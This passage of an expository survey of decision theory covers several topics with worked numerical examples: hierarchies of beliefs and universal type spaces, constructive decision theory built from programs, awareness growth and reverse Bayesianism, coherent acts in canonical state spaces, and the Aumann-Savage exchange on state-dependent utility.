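4. Continue in the same way, so that Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ × Δ(Sₙ₋₁), where S₀ is Ω and Δ(S) is the set of probability functions on S.

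A player's beliefs at each level must agree with her beliefs at lower levels about the questions they have in common. No finite level is complete, because Omar also has beliefs about the beliefs Nadia holds at that level. As with an infinite horizon, the construction needs a space defined in terms of itself. A player's type is a full description of her beliefs, so Nadia's types should correspond one to one with probability functions over demand and Omar's types, and vice versa. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that such a space exists under certain topological assumptions.

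John Harsanyi had already found a shorter description in 1967, in which each state of the world specifies the facts and gives each player a probability function over the states. Suppose there are only two states, one with high demand and one with low demand. Nadia has seen a forecast and knows which state is actual, while Omar gives each a probability of 1/2. These two states are enough to generate an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. If demand is high, Omar gives a probability of 1/2 to Nadia's being certain that it is high, Nadia is certain that he does so, and so on.

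Epstein and Wang (1996) object in *"Beliefs about Beliefs" without Probabilities* that both methods assume each player has probabilities. Savage described the states first and then stated axioms from which probabilities followed. If the states already include everyone's probabilities, they can't be used to test whether a player satisfies those axioms. People with Ellsberg's preferences have no single probability function to put into the description of a state.

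Epstein and Wang solve this by replacing beliefs with preferences. At each level, a state adds the other player's ranking of acts defined on the previous level, such as an act that pays off if Nadia would rather bet on high demand than on low. They prove that a complete space still exists, in which a player's types correspond to preferences over acts whose payoffs depend on the facts and the other player's type. "Omar maximises expected utility" is then an event that may be true in some states and false in others, and players can be uncertain about it.

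Epstein and Wang still require every ranking to be complete and to favour acts that yield more in every state. In *Subjective Expected Utility in Games*, Di Tillio (2006) assumes less for games with finitely many strategies and outcomes. Preferences must be reflexive, meaning that every act is at least as good as itself, transitive, and monotonely continuous. Monotone continuity means that if act f is better than act g, and a sequence of events shrinks until no state is left, then changing either act to a fixed outcome on a late enough event leaves f better. Di Tillio constructs a space that contains every well-behaved model of this kind, and only then imposes Savage's axioms.

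In Di Tillio's space, the hierarchy supplies infinitely many states without any coin tosses, but P6, Savage's axiom about dividing the states, means roughly that no player can be sure that the others' hierarchies belong to some finite set. Omar is sure that Nadia has one of only two hierarchies, so he violates P6 in this space. Savage's theorem therefore doesn't support the simple models that make Harsanyi's method convenient unless the modeller adds some other source of uncertainty.

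Di Tillio sees an advantage in having only finitely many acts at each level, because someone could then in principle discover a player's preferences by asking a finite number of questions at each level. But the number of acts quickly becomes enormous. With two levels of demand and two choices for each shopkeeper, there are eight situations, and with two possible outcomes there are 2⁸ = 256 acts. These acts can be strictly ranked in more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways, and an act at the next level must specify an outcome for every combination of a situation and both players' rankings.

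Meier (2006), in *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces*, asks whether one type space can contain all the others. He calls a space universal if every other space with the same players and facts can be mapped into it in exactly one way without changing anyone's beliefs. Analysts who use a universal space do not risk leaving out a type that matters. Earlier proofs that such a space exists assumed countable additivity, which Savage's theory does not assume.

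This assumption matters at the first infinite level, which comes after all the finite ones. Suppose someone is certain of each event in an infinite list. Countable additivity requires her to be certain that they all occur together, but finite additivity alone allows her to give this any probability, even zero. Aviad Heifetz showed that, under finite additivity, a player's beliefs at every finite level can therefore leave open what she believes at the first infinite level. Di Tillio avoids the problem by assuming monotone continuity, which is equivalent to countable additivity for a player who satisfies Savage's axioms.

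Meier's result depends on which sets of states count as events. Suppose the modeller fixes an infinite number κ and requires that any combination of fewer than κ events also be an event. The smallest infinite κ covers only finite combinations, and the next gives Savage's σ-algebras. A universal space exists for every κ that meets a technical condition called regularity. If every set of states must be an event, no universal space exists when there are at least two players and two possible facts.

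Suppose a universal space existed in which every set was an event. Its states form a set of some fixed size, so for some cardinal κ, combinations of fewer than κ events would be enough to express every difference in belief between them. Every other space maps into this one without changing beliefs, so the same κ would be enough for those spaces too. But Meier shows that for every κ, some space has two states that agree on everything these combinations can express and differ once larger combinations are allowed, so no such universal space exists. A modeller who wants a universal space for players with Savage's kind of beliefs must therefore first decide which sets of states the players can have beliefs about.

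## Deriving the space from the agent's own description

In most of the theories so far, the modeller writes down the states and outcomes before the agent ranks anything. (Kreps's menus are a partial exception, because the theorist infers the diner's future tastes from her ranking.) But people usually say things like "I'll cycle unless it rains" rather than describe their options as functions from states to outcomes. Blume, Easley and Halpern's *Constructive Decision Theory* (2021) starts from descriptions of this kind and derives the states and outcomes from how the agent ranks those descriptions.

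### Options as programs

The construction begins with tests and primitive choices. A test is a statement that is either true or false, such as "it is raining". A primitive choice is a simple action, such as taking the train. The agent can combine tests using "and" and "not". She can also combine any test with two choices to make a new choice, "if this test holds, do a, otherwise do b". Blume and colleagues call these new choices programs, and one program can contain another.

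With n basic tests, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, called atoms. A program selects one primitive choice at each atom. The agent may also have a theory, a set of tests she takes for granted, such as "if it is raining, the roads are wet". Her theory rules out any atom that contradicts it.

A commuter whose only test is whether it is raining, and whose only primitive choices are the train and her bicycle, has four distinct programs. She can always take the train, always cycle, take the train only if it rains, or cycle only if it rains. Blume and colleagues don't require her to rank every program her language allows, and they let her leave some pairs unranked.

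### The cancellation axiom

The main axiom concerns two equally long lists of programs. It applies when, at each atom, both lists contain the same primitive choices the same number of times. If the agent finds every program in the first list except the last at least as good as its counterpart in the second, she must find the last program in the second list at least as good as its counterpart in the first.

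For example, one list might contain "train if it rains, otherwise cycle" and "cycle if it rains, otherwise train", while the other contains "always train" and "always cycle". Each list has one train journey and one bicycle ride in the rain, and one of each in dry weather. So if the commuter finds "train if it rains, otherwise cycle" at least as good as "always train", she must find "always cycle" at least as good as "cycle if it rains, otherwise train". Both comparisons depend on whether she would rather cycle than take the train in dry weather, much as in Savage's P2.

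Longer lists give stronger restrictions. Suppose she can also walk:

| | First list: rain / dry | Second list: rain / dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | train / cycle | cycle / train |
| 2 | cycle / walk | walk / cycle |
| 3 | walk / train | train / walk |

If she finds the first program at least as good in rows 1 and 2, she must find the second at least as good in row 3. Anyone who adds up a value for the rainy choice and a value for the dry one will comply, because the two lists have the same total. Blume and colleagues describe a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the principle behind P2 but violates cancellation, so cancellation is the stronger requirement. When the agent leaves some programs unranked, they use a slightly stronger version of cancellation that allows the last pair of programs to appear several times.

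### From programs to states and outcomes

Suppose the agent has a complete ranking of a given set of programs. Blume and colleagues prove that it satisfies cancellation if and only if there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which she maximises expected utility. Their proof constructs them as follows:

1. Give each combination of an atom and a primitive choice a number, so that programs with higher totals are better. Each preference is an inequality between two totals, and cancellation guarantees that some set of numbers satisfies them all.
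2. Let each atom that the agent's theory allows be a state, and let each combination, such as "cycling in the rain", be an outcome.
3. Choose any positive probabilities for the states, and divide each number by the probability of its state to get the outcome's utility.

The last step leaves the agent's beliefs almost entirely open. Here are two representations of a commuter who most prefers to take the train only if it rains:

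| | Train in rain | Cycle in rain | Train when dry | Cycle when dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from step 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility if rain has probability 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Utility if rain has probability 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 1.11 | 2.22 |

In both cases, her favourite program has an expected utility of 5, always taking the train has 4, always cycling has 2, and cycling only in the rain has 1. This is an extreme form of the problem of state-dependent utility, because no outcome occurs in more than one state. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

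They also cite Kamil Grabiszewski's supporting result that, in a finite version of Savage's framework, an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive and monotonic always maximises expected utility in some larger model. Expected utility therefore gets most of its content from what the states and outcomes mean. Cancellation still rules out some rankings of programs, but the construction doesn't reveal how likely the commuter thinks rain is.

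A theorist who wants tighter limits can require outcomes to be amounts of money. Blume and colleagues then need further axioms, for example that the agent ranks these outcomes the same way whichever test holds. They also need more states, to hold detail that the fixed outcomes leave out. Suppose an agent has no tests at all and ranks 100 shares of Alphabet between $50,000 and nothing. With only one state, the shares would have to yield one of the two amounts, and she would be indifferent between the shares and that amount. So the construction adds a second state, and the shares yield $50,000 in one and nothing in the other. We can think of these as states in which Alphabet is a good or a bad investment, although the agent has no words for that distinction.

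If the agent leaves some programs unranked, each state can also specify one way to complete her ranking. The model then represents her as uncertain about her own preferences.

### Equivalent descriptions

Because the agent ranks descriptions, it can value the same option differently under two descriptions. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group learned how many patients out of 100 would survive. With surgery, 90 live through the initial period, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. The other group got the same figures as numbers of deaths. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

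In the program model, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate tests. If the agent's theory makes the two tests equivalent, cancellation requires her to be indifferent between programs that differ only in which one they use. If it doesn't, some atoms make one test true and the other false, and she can prefer surgery under one description and radiation under the other. An earlier version of the paper, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), adds that she may strictly prefer surgery under one description to surgery under the other.

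Some equivalences are purely logical. Suppose one option pays £100 if "(A and B) or C" is true, and another pays £100 if "(A or C) and (B or C)" is true. These conditions always agree, but many people would need time to see it. Blume and colleagues represent such people by letting compound conditions be true or false independently of their parts, which adds logically impossible states. If someone gives a probability of 0.5 to both conditions being true, 0.2 to only the second being true, and 0.3 to neither being true, the first option has an expected payoff of £50 for her and the second £70.

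Blume and colleagues argue that an experimenter who finds a violation of expected utility has tested both whether people maximise expected utility and whether they understand the options as the experimenter does. They are right, but their model could explain away too many violations if the theorist were free to assign each subject a new theory after seeing the choices. It also doesn't explain why the mortality figures made radiation more popular instead of less. It does make the useful prediction that someone who comes to accept that "90 live" and "10 die" are equivalent should choose the same way under both descriptions.

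### Unawareness and zero probability

An agent may also have no test for a possibility, a problem that standard decision theory does not address. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes its state space as a list of "known unknowns" and calls the problem of unconceived alternatives hugely difficult.

The simplest treatment would give every unconceived possibility a probability of zero. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows why this is wrong, using the example of someone buying a firm that might face a lawsuit. She can sign one of three contracts:

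- Contract 1 makes the buyer responsible for the lawsuit.
- Contract 2 makes the seller responsible.
- Contract 3 also makes the seller responsible, but the buyer must pay the seller extra if there is no lawsuit.

A buyer who gives the lawsuit a probability of zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2, but she prefers contract 2 to contract 3 because she expects to pay the extra amount under contract 3. A buyer who is certain there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but prefers them to contract 1. To be indifferent between all three, a buyer who had considered the lawsuit would have to give both it and its absence a probability of zero, which is impossible, so a buyer with these preferences must be unaware of the lawsuit.

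Schipper represents awareness with a family of state spaces ordered by how much they describe. One space might describe only a firm's sales, another only its legal disputes, and a richer one both. Each state in a richer space corresponds to one state in a poorer space, found by deleting the facts that the poorer space cannot describe. The agent has a separate preference ranking for each space. She evaluates an act such as "buy the firm" by what it yields in the states of the space she is aware of, so the same act can mean different things to her as her awareness grows.

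Within each space, Schipper uses Anscombe and Aumann's axioms to derive probabilities and utilities. He then proves that an agent is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null. If both were null for an event she was aware of, she would be indifferent between all acts, which the axioms rule out.

A practical difficulty is that a buyer who reads contract 3 will probably learn about the lawsuit from the clause that mentions it. Schipper concedes that choices reveal very little about unawareness if describing an act can change what the agent is aware of.

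*Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (2025) uses an ordered family of spaces to study how people choose partners. Each space covers a set of characteristics that matter to people, and their preferences can change when they become aware of more characteristics.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities. When an agent learns that a state isn't actual, she gives it a probability of zero and scales up the probabilities of the others, keeping their ratios. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) applies the same idea to an agent who gains possibilities.

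*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) describes a construction in which states are functions from acts to outcomes, so each state specifies what every available act would yield. With two acts and two outcomes, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third outcome gives 3² = 9 states, by adding states that the agent had not conceived. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8, by dividing each old state in two.

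Suppose a doctor has one drug and knows of two possible results. She gives a probability of 0.6 to the drug's curing a patient and 0.4 to its doing nothing. She then discovers that the drug might make the patient worse, and gives this new state a probability of 0.1. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other two share the remaining 0.9 in the same ratio as before:

- Cure: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- Nothing: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

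If she later rules out the new state, ordinary updating takes her back to 0.54/0.9 = 0.6 and 0.36/0.9 = 0.4.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. They take as axioms that new acts don't change how the agent ranks lotteries and, roughly, that she keeps her preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. Before the discovery, the doctor is indifferent between £100 if the drug does nothing and a two-thirds chance of £100 if it cures the patient, since 0.4 = 2/3 × 0.6. Neither bet pays if the patient gets worse, so she should still be indifferent after the discovery. "Nothing" must therefore still be two thirds as probable as "cure".

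The axioms don't determine how probable the new state should be, so the doctor could have given it 0.01 or 0.5. A later version of *Reverse Bayesianism* also covers an agent who already knows about an act and an outcome, but discovers that the act can have that outcome. Her discovery makes a null event non-null. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) then studied discoveries that rule out some old states as well as adding new ones.

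### When outcomes change too

Karni and Vierø let the agent discover new outcomes, but not divide old ones. Dietrich allows both, for states as well as outcomes. Someone who plans a nuclear power plant without thinking of tsunamis has a state space that is not exhaustive. If she thinks of tsunamis but not of the direction they might come from, her space is exhaustive in this respect but coarse.

Dietrich starts from a set of objective states and a set of objective outcomes. At each level of awareness, the agent's own states and outcomes are groups of the objective ones, some of which may belong to no group. The grouping can affect whether an act is constant. If the cook in the omelet example thinks only about whether he will have an omelet, breaking the sixth egg into a saucer is a constant act. It stops being constant once he distinguishes five-egg omelets from six-egg ones.

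Six axioms characterise an agent who maximises expected utility at every level of awareness and follows three rules when moving between them:

- The utilities of outcomes that have not changed may be rescaled, but only by a positive linear transformation.
- The probabilities of events that have not changed keep their ratios.
- Enough probabilities never change at all. Dietrich interprets these as objective risks.

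For example, if the traveller hears about Dublin, her utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff might change from 0, 3/4 and 1 to 10, 40 and 50. Dietrich shows that the modeller cannot always avoid such changes by choosing convenient scales.

If awareness never changes, the axioms reduce to Savage's. Otherwise the agent may have finitely many states at every level, which Savage's theory does not allow.

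Suppose an outcome splits, as when the traveller starts to distinguish Bangkok in the rain from Bangkok in the sun. Both outcomes are new, so none of the three rules connects their utilities to the old utility of Bangkok. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of Bangkok must be a probability-weighted average of their desirabilities. Dietrich's rules seem more realistic for a traveller who had never thought about the weather, but they give her less guidance.

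### Should old ratios survive?

Reverse Bayesianism has a problem if it applies to every proposition the agent already had in mind. Before the doctor discovered that the drug could cause harm, she gave "the drug cures" and "the drug has an effect" the same probability, 0.6, because a cure was the only effect she knew of. Afterwards, she gave "the drug cures" 0.54 and "the drug has an effect" 0.64. The ratio between "has an effect" and "does nothing" therefore rose from 1.5 to about 1.8. If she had kept every ratio the same, "has an effect" and "cures" would still be equally probable, so harm would have to have a probability of zero.

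In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) raises a problem for the general version of reverse Bayesianism, which Bradley and others endorse. She argues that no plausible restriction of it gives the right results. In her view, we have to consider the attitudes agents are disposed to have towards propositions they are not yet aware of.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that awareness grows in two stages. The agent first revises the space of possibilities and then extends her beliefs to it, and Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. In the drug example, the doctor would first decide that "has an effect" now includes harm. She could then keep the ratio between her probabilities for the old states, cure and nothing, without keeping the ratio for the two sentences. This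 handles the example well, but most of the difficulty is now in explaining the first stage.

A second objection is that a new idea can make old evidence relevant. Suppose it occurs to the doctor for the first time that grapefruit juice might interfere with the drug, and she remembers that her patient drinks it every morning. She should now be less confident of a cure, although she has learned nothing new about the patient.

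Evan Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) suggests a reply, which is to treat the change as an expansion of awareness followed by ordinary updating. The doctor first divides her two states:

| | Drinks juice | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The rows still add up to 0.6 and 0.4, so this step satisfies reverse Bayesianism. She then learns that the patient drinks juice and updates the probability of a cure to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. She has moved the ratio from 3:2 to 1:3 without breaking either rule.

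The reply is convincing when we know what the agent remembered. Without that information, a theorist who sees the doctor's new probabilities can always divide the old states so that some piece of evidence would produce them, provided that no probability is zero. The reply can then explain any such change, which gives reverse Bayesianism the same weakness as the unrestricted redescription of outcomes.

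The way an agent becomes aware of something can also be informative. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models agents who learn from discovering that they had been unaware of something, which can change how they compare the old possibilities. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a principal who is unaware of some costs an agent might have. An agent who brings them up may do so for his own benefit, and some of the types the principal now knows about might have had no reason to speak. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to types the principal still cannot rule out.

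Philosophers have several arguments for the standard way of updating on evidence, but Pettigrew says in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that they have no satisfactory account of awareness growth. Keeping the old probability ratios seems a sensible default when a discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities. The case of the doctor who thinks of grapefruit juice shows why this can't be a universal rule for final beliefs.

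### An outcome for what the agent has not thought of

Schipper and Dietrich both compare levels of awareness using a fuller space that the agent may not have. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2025) begins with two people with different languages and asks how each would translate what the other says. It does not assume a fuller space.

Suppose one person describes oil prices in steps of $10 and another in steps of ¥100, worth $15. The second person's "between ¥500 and ¥700" means between $75 and $105, which the first person cannot express exactly. The closest narrower statement is "between $80 and $100", and the closest broader one is "between $70 and $110". If the first person assigns these probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the second person's statement has a probability between the two. Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that translations satisfying their axioms exist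 exactly when both languages can describe events in one joint state space.

Now suppose that only the second person knows oil prices can be negative, as they briefly were in 2020. "Below ¥200" then includes prices that the first person cannot conceive of, so no ordinary statement in her language is broad enough to translate it. Guerdjikova and colleagues translate it with a special symbol that means everything she is aware of and possibly more. She can divide the event it represents only as finely as her language already allows, and the event may have no negation.

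An agent who suspects that her list is incomplete can reserve some probability for what it omits. The doctor might begin with 0.54 for a cure, 0.36 for nothing and 0.1 for "something else". If she then learns that the drug can cause a rash, she can divide the 0.1 into, say, 0.06 for a rash and 0.04 for anything else, without changing the other two probabilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues against the many philosophers who think that catch-all propositions like this are defective and that Bayesians therefore cannot account for growing awareness. On her view, becoming more aware means drawing finer distinctions, which the orthodox theory already handles well.

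The probability of a surprise can also change with experience. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models an agent who samples objects, some of a kind she has never seen. When she finds a new object, she keeps the relative probabilities of the familiar ones. She can also revise her probability of finding another new one, even after drawing a familiar object.

Giving the catch-all a utility is harder. Karni and Vierø (2014) axiomatise preferences that reveal both how likely the agent thinks she is to discover an unknown outcome and what utility she gives it, although the outcome may not exist. In Jeffrey's theory, this utility would be an average over all the ways "something else" could be true, but the agent cannot list them.

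The average also causes a problem when the doctor learns more about the outcomes it covers. Suppose she gave "something else" a desirability of −10 and then assigns −4 to a rash. With the probabilities above, the average stays at −10 only if the remaining possibilities have a desirability of −19, since (0.06 × −4 + 0.04 × −19)/0.1 = −10. But learning that one side effect is mild is no reason to think the others are worse. She would do better to revise the −10, which means it was a guess about an average rather than a settled preference.

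Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, build such a guess into a model of an agent who learns how her actions affect the world. Let v* be the value she expects from learning something unforeseeable, and let ξ(a) be the probability that action a will surprise her. The action's value is then

ξ(a)v* + (1 − ξ(a))V(a),

where V(a) is the value she expects if it does not surprise her, including the value of her later decisions.

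The main example is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People started breeding cobras to collect the money, and many of the snakes escaped. In the paper, the governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but the bounty actually gives him −5. Suppose we consider only the immediate result, and he had thought that only the bounty could cause a surprise, that the chance of one was ξ, and that it would be worth −5. The bounty's expected utility would then have been −1 − 4ξ, so he should have rejected it if ξ was more than 1/4, even if he had never thought of cobra farms.

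The same choice could reflect different attitudes. A surprise with probability 1/4 and value −5 makes the bounty worth −2, and so does one with probability 1/2 and value −3. Offering him a prize if anything unforeseen happens would help to distinguish these cases, but only if the surprise would not change how much the prize was worth to him. He can hardly judge that before he knows what the surprise is.

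People often know something about what they cannot fully describe. *Partial Awareness* (2018) gives the example of someone who values a quantum computer more than an ordinary one without knowing exactly how to define a quantum computer. The paper also considers a stricter principle, which requires an agent to value two objects equally unless they differ in some property she is aware of. Under that principle, she could prefer the quantum computer only if she were aware of such a difference, for example in its speed at certain tasks. A doctor can also give "an unknown side effect" a rough utility based on the side effects of similar drugs, but she has much less information for assigning a utility to "anything I have not thought of".

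## Which acts and outcomes count as possible

An agent who sets aside some probability for outcomes she has not thought of is trying to include every possibility in her model. Savage's critics complain instead that his model includes much that is impossible, though they do not all mean the same thing by "impossible".

A description is logically possible if it does not contradict itself, and physically possible if it breaks no law of nature. A good omelet made with a rotten egg is logically possible, since we can imagine a miracle, but it isn't physically possible. An outcome is producible if some action open to the agent could bring it about. Someone planning a picnic cannot produce a sunny afternoon, even though one is physically possible. Something is possible as far as the agent knows if her beliefs do not rule it out. Those beliefs can rule out the truth, as when a cook is certain that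 a rotten egg is good, or leave open something impossible, as when someone who is bad at arithmetic takes seriously an answer that could not be right.

Savage required states to be logically consistent, but let acts pair them with outcomes in any way. Jeffrey and Bolker used the agent's beliefs to determine what is possible, leaving out every proposition with probability zero. Blume, Easley and Halpern also used the agent's beliefs, since their states are the combinations of tests that the agent's own theory allows. Other economists build states from what the agent's actions could produce, which makes it easy to see which of Savage's acts are impossible.

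### Acts that no action could produce

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, uses the construction described earlier for growing awareness, in which each state specifies what every action would lead to. The canonical state space contains every state of this kind. Suppose someone can either own a firm or not, and will get either $100 or nothing. There are then four states:

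| Action | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

An act in Savage's sense assigns one of the two outcomes to each of the four states, so there are 2⁴ = 16 acts. Schipper calls an act coherent if it gives each state only an outcome that some available action could produce there. A coherent act must pay $100 in s₁, where both actions pay $100, and nothing in s₄, where neither pays anything. It can pay either amount in s₂ and s₃, so only four acts are coherent:

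- Owning the firm pays $100 in s₁ and s₂.
- Not owning it pays $100 in s₁ and s₃.
- A contract to own the firm in s₂ but not in s₃ pays $100 in s₁, s₂ and s₃.
- A contract to own it in s₃ but not in s₂ pays $100 only in s₁.

Neither constant act is among them. No action could produce $100 in s₄, and no action could produce $0 in s₁.

With n actions and m outcomes, there are mⁿ states and m^(mⁿ) acts. Three actions and three outcomes give 27 states and 3²⁷ acts, or about 7.6 trillion. To count the coherent acts, we multiply the numbers of different outcomes available in each state. Three of the 27 states have one outcome available, 18 have two and six have all three, so there are 2¹⁸ × 3⁶ coherent acts, or about 191 million, which is roughly one act in 40,000. If there are at least two outcomes, no constant act is coherent, because for any outcome there is a state in which every action leads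 to something else.

If the modeller adds a third action to the firm example so that some action can pay $100 in s₄, there are eight states, and in one of them all three actions still pay nothing.

Smaller state spaces have incoherent acts too. In the omelet table, three outcomes are possible if the sixth egg is good and three different ones if it is rotten. So only 9 of the 36 acts are coherent, and none of them is constant.

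### Three remedies

Schipper considers three ways of dealing with incoherent acts and finds each unsatisfactory. One is to keep only the states in which every outcome is available. In the firm example these are s₂ and s₃, and all four acts on them are coherent, including the constant ones. But this assumes, without evidence from the agent's choices, that she gives no probability to s₁ and s₄, where owning the firm makes no difference. It also fails when there are more outcomes than actions, because every outcome cannot then be available in the same state. The omelet table has three actions and six outcomes, so no states would be left.

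The modeller could instead keep all the states and have the agent rank only coherent acts. Every coherent act pays the same in s₁, so the agent is bound to be indifferent between them given s₁, and the theory treats s₁ as null whatever she believes. This is harmless if she maximises expected utility, because a state in which all her options pay the same cannot affect her choice. But it can matter under other rules. Consider an agent who has more than one probability function and judges each action by its lowest expected value:

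| Action | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $132 | $0 | −$36 |
| Second | $36 | $60 | −$36 |

Suppose one of her probability functions gives each state 1/3, and the other gives the states 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The first action has expected values of $32 and $24, and the second has $20 and $30, so she chooses the first. If the modeller drops s₃ and scales up the other probabilities, the expected values become $66 and $44 for the first action and $48 and $52 for the second. She now chooses the second, although the modeller has only removed a state in which both actions lose $36.

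The remaining remedy is to let the agent rank incoherent acts. Schipper sees some realism in this, since people sign contracts with contradictory clauses and end up in court over what the clauses mean. But it is unclear how an experimenter could offer anyone a choice between incoherent acts. He thinks most decision theorists have tacitly accepted such acts anyway, which suggests that the field depends less on observable choices than they often claim.

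### What choices could reveal

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, argue that nobody could observe most of the preferences that Savage requires, even in principle. They describe his acts as "two orders of magnitude" more numerous than the agent's available actions, meaning two rounds of exponentiation, not a factor of 100. In the earlier example, three actions gave 27 states, which gave 7.6 trillion acts.

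Gilboa and colleagues give the example of Mary, who leaves one job for another. A state has to specify her future salary in each job, and perhaps also her colleagues, what she would learn, and whether promotion would depend on her effort. An observer who sees her change jobs can build many models in which she prefers one act to another, and her behavior doesn't show which model is hers. Each model also contains countless pairs of acts that nobody has seen her choose between. Gilboa and colleagues accept that Savage's axioms have a clear meaning for bets on balls in an urn, where everyone can see what the states are.

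They also object to assigning probabilities to states that describe everything relevant. Any evidence that could help the agent set these probabilities is itself relevant, so the states must already describe it. The agent must therefore choose her probabilities before she has any evidence to base them on.

In the firm example, Gilboa and others claimed that an observer could see only one comparison, between owning the firm and not owning it. Schipper correctly replies that the agent could choose among all four coherent acts, which gives six comparisons. But in each of the other five, one act never pays less than the other, so an observer can learn only whether the agent gives any probability to s₂, s₃ or the two together. Only the original comparison shows which of s₂ and s₃ the agent thinks more probable, and none of the six reveals anything about s₁ or s₄.

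Even coherent acts may not be real options. In *States of nature and the nature of states*, Karni (2017) also builds states from actions and outcomes, and stresses that an agent never learns exactly which state is actual. A patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins cannot find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. So nobody could carry out a plan to go to whichever hospital's surgery would succeed.

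Karni nevertheless thinks that theorists can measure probabilities without impossible acts, because they can offer bets. Suppose the action is running a race between two horses, Incumbent and Challenger, and the three states are a win for Incumbent, a win for Challenger and a dead heat. A constant act that yields a win for Incumbent in every state is impossible, because in one of those states Challenger wins. But a bet that pays money if Incumbent wins is possible, because the money is separate from the result of the race and a bookmaker can attach any amount to any result.

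This is a good answer for races and elections, because everyone can see who won. It does not help with Mary, whose reasons may depend on what would have happened in the job she left.

Karni's version of the omelet problem also shows how beliefs can determine the states. The cook can inspect the egg in the bowl, inspect it in a saucer, or throw it away. Either inspection has two possible results. Throwing the egg away has only one observable result, a five-egg omelet, since the cook never learns whether the egg was good. This gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states, whereas all assignments of Savage's six outcomes to the three actions would give 216. In two of the four states, the inspections would give conflicting results. If the cook thinks that inspections never fail, he rules these two out, and Savage's two states remain. Karni sees it as an advantage that the cook, not the modeller, decides this.

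### One extra ball

The choice of states can also determine whether an agent has violated an axiom. Schipper shows this with a version of Ellsberg's paradox that has 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue. Bet A pays $100 on red, B on green, C on red or blue, and D on green or blue. People usually choose A over B and D over C. With three states, one for each colour, these choices violate Savage's P2. A and B both pay nothing on blue, and C and D are the same two bets with $100 added on blue. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

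Four actions and two outcomes give 2⁴ = 16 canonical states, and the three colours account for only three of them. The others represent possibilities that the experimenter's description excludes, but a subject may not entirely trust the experimenter. Suppose her probabilities are those of an urn with 30 balls of each colour and one extra ball, on which A and D pay and B and C do not:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Green (30) | Blue (30) | Extra (1) | Expected value |
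|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 | $34 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 | $66 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $67 |

A and D now have the higher expected values. P2 no longer connects the two choices, because A and C pay different amounts on the extra ball. Schipper concludes that an analyst can be completely wrong about whether someone violates an axiom unless the analyst uses exactly the same states as the agent.

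The logic is correct, but the extra ball is a poor explanation of what people do. In one of the 16 states, B and C pay and A and D do not. If a subject considers this state as likely as the extra ball, the two cancel out, and distrust of the experimenter is no reason to favour either.

An experiment could also test the explanation. Suppose a subject who maximises expected value still chose A and D when they paid only $90 and the other bets paid $100. If she assigns probability only to the states in the table, she must give the extra state a probability of more than 1/19, equivalent to adding more than five balls to the original 90. The explanation would then attribute a lot of distrust to her on the basis of her bets alone.

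### Aumann's letter and the cancelled flight

In his January 1971 letter to Savage raising the problem of state-dependent utility, Aumann also complained that Savage's theory allowed nonsensical acts such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." Savage replied that he found this "fanciful", but not nonsense.

Karni describes Aumann's original example. A man loves his wife so much that life without her would hardly be worth living. She falls ill and needs an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 either on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He may prefer to bet on her survival, although he thinks both bets are equally likely to win, because $100 would be almost worthless to him without her. Aumann concluded that nothing in this situation is a consequence in Savage's sense, which requires a value that does not depend on the state.

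In his reply, Savage defended departing somewhat from common sense to fit more decisions into his framework. He said he would not mind being hanged if it did no harm to his health or reputation. He could also imagine that "the lady dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". The husband must be able to imagine this too, because Savage's framework includes a constant act that yields a healthy wife in every state, including the one where she dies.

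Karni blames the choice of states, since the wife's death is both a state and an outcome. In his version, a state specifies whether she would live with the operation and whether she would live without it. He then adds an imaginary treatment that is certain to save her. Choosing this treatment is a constant act that yields her survival in every state, and it is physically unavailable but not absurd.

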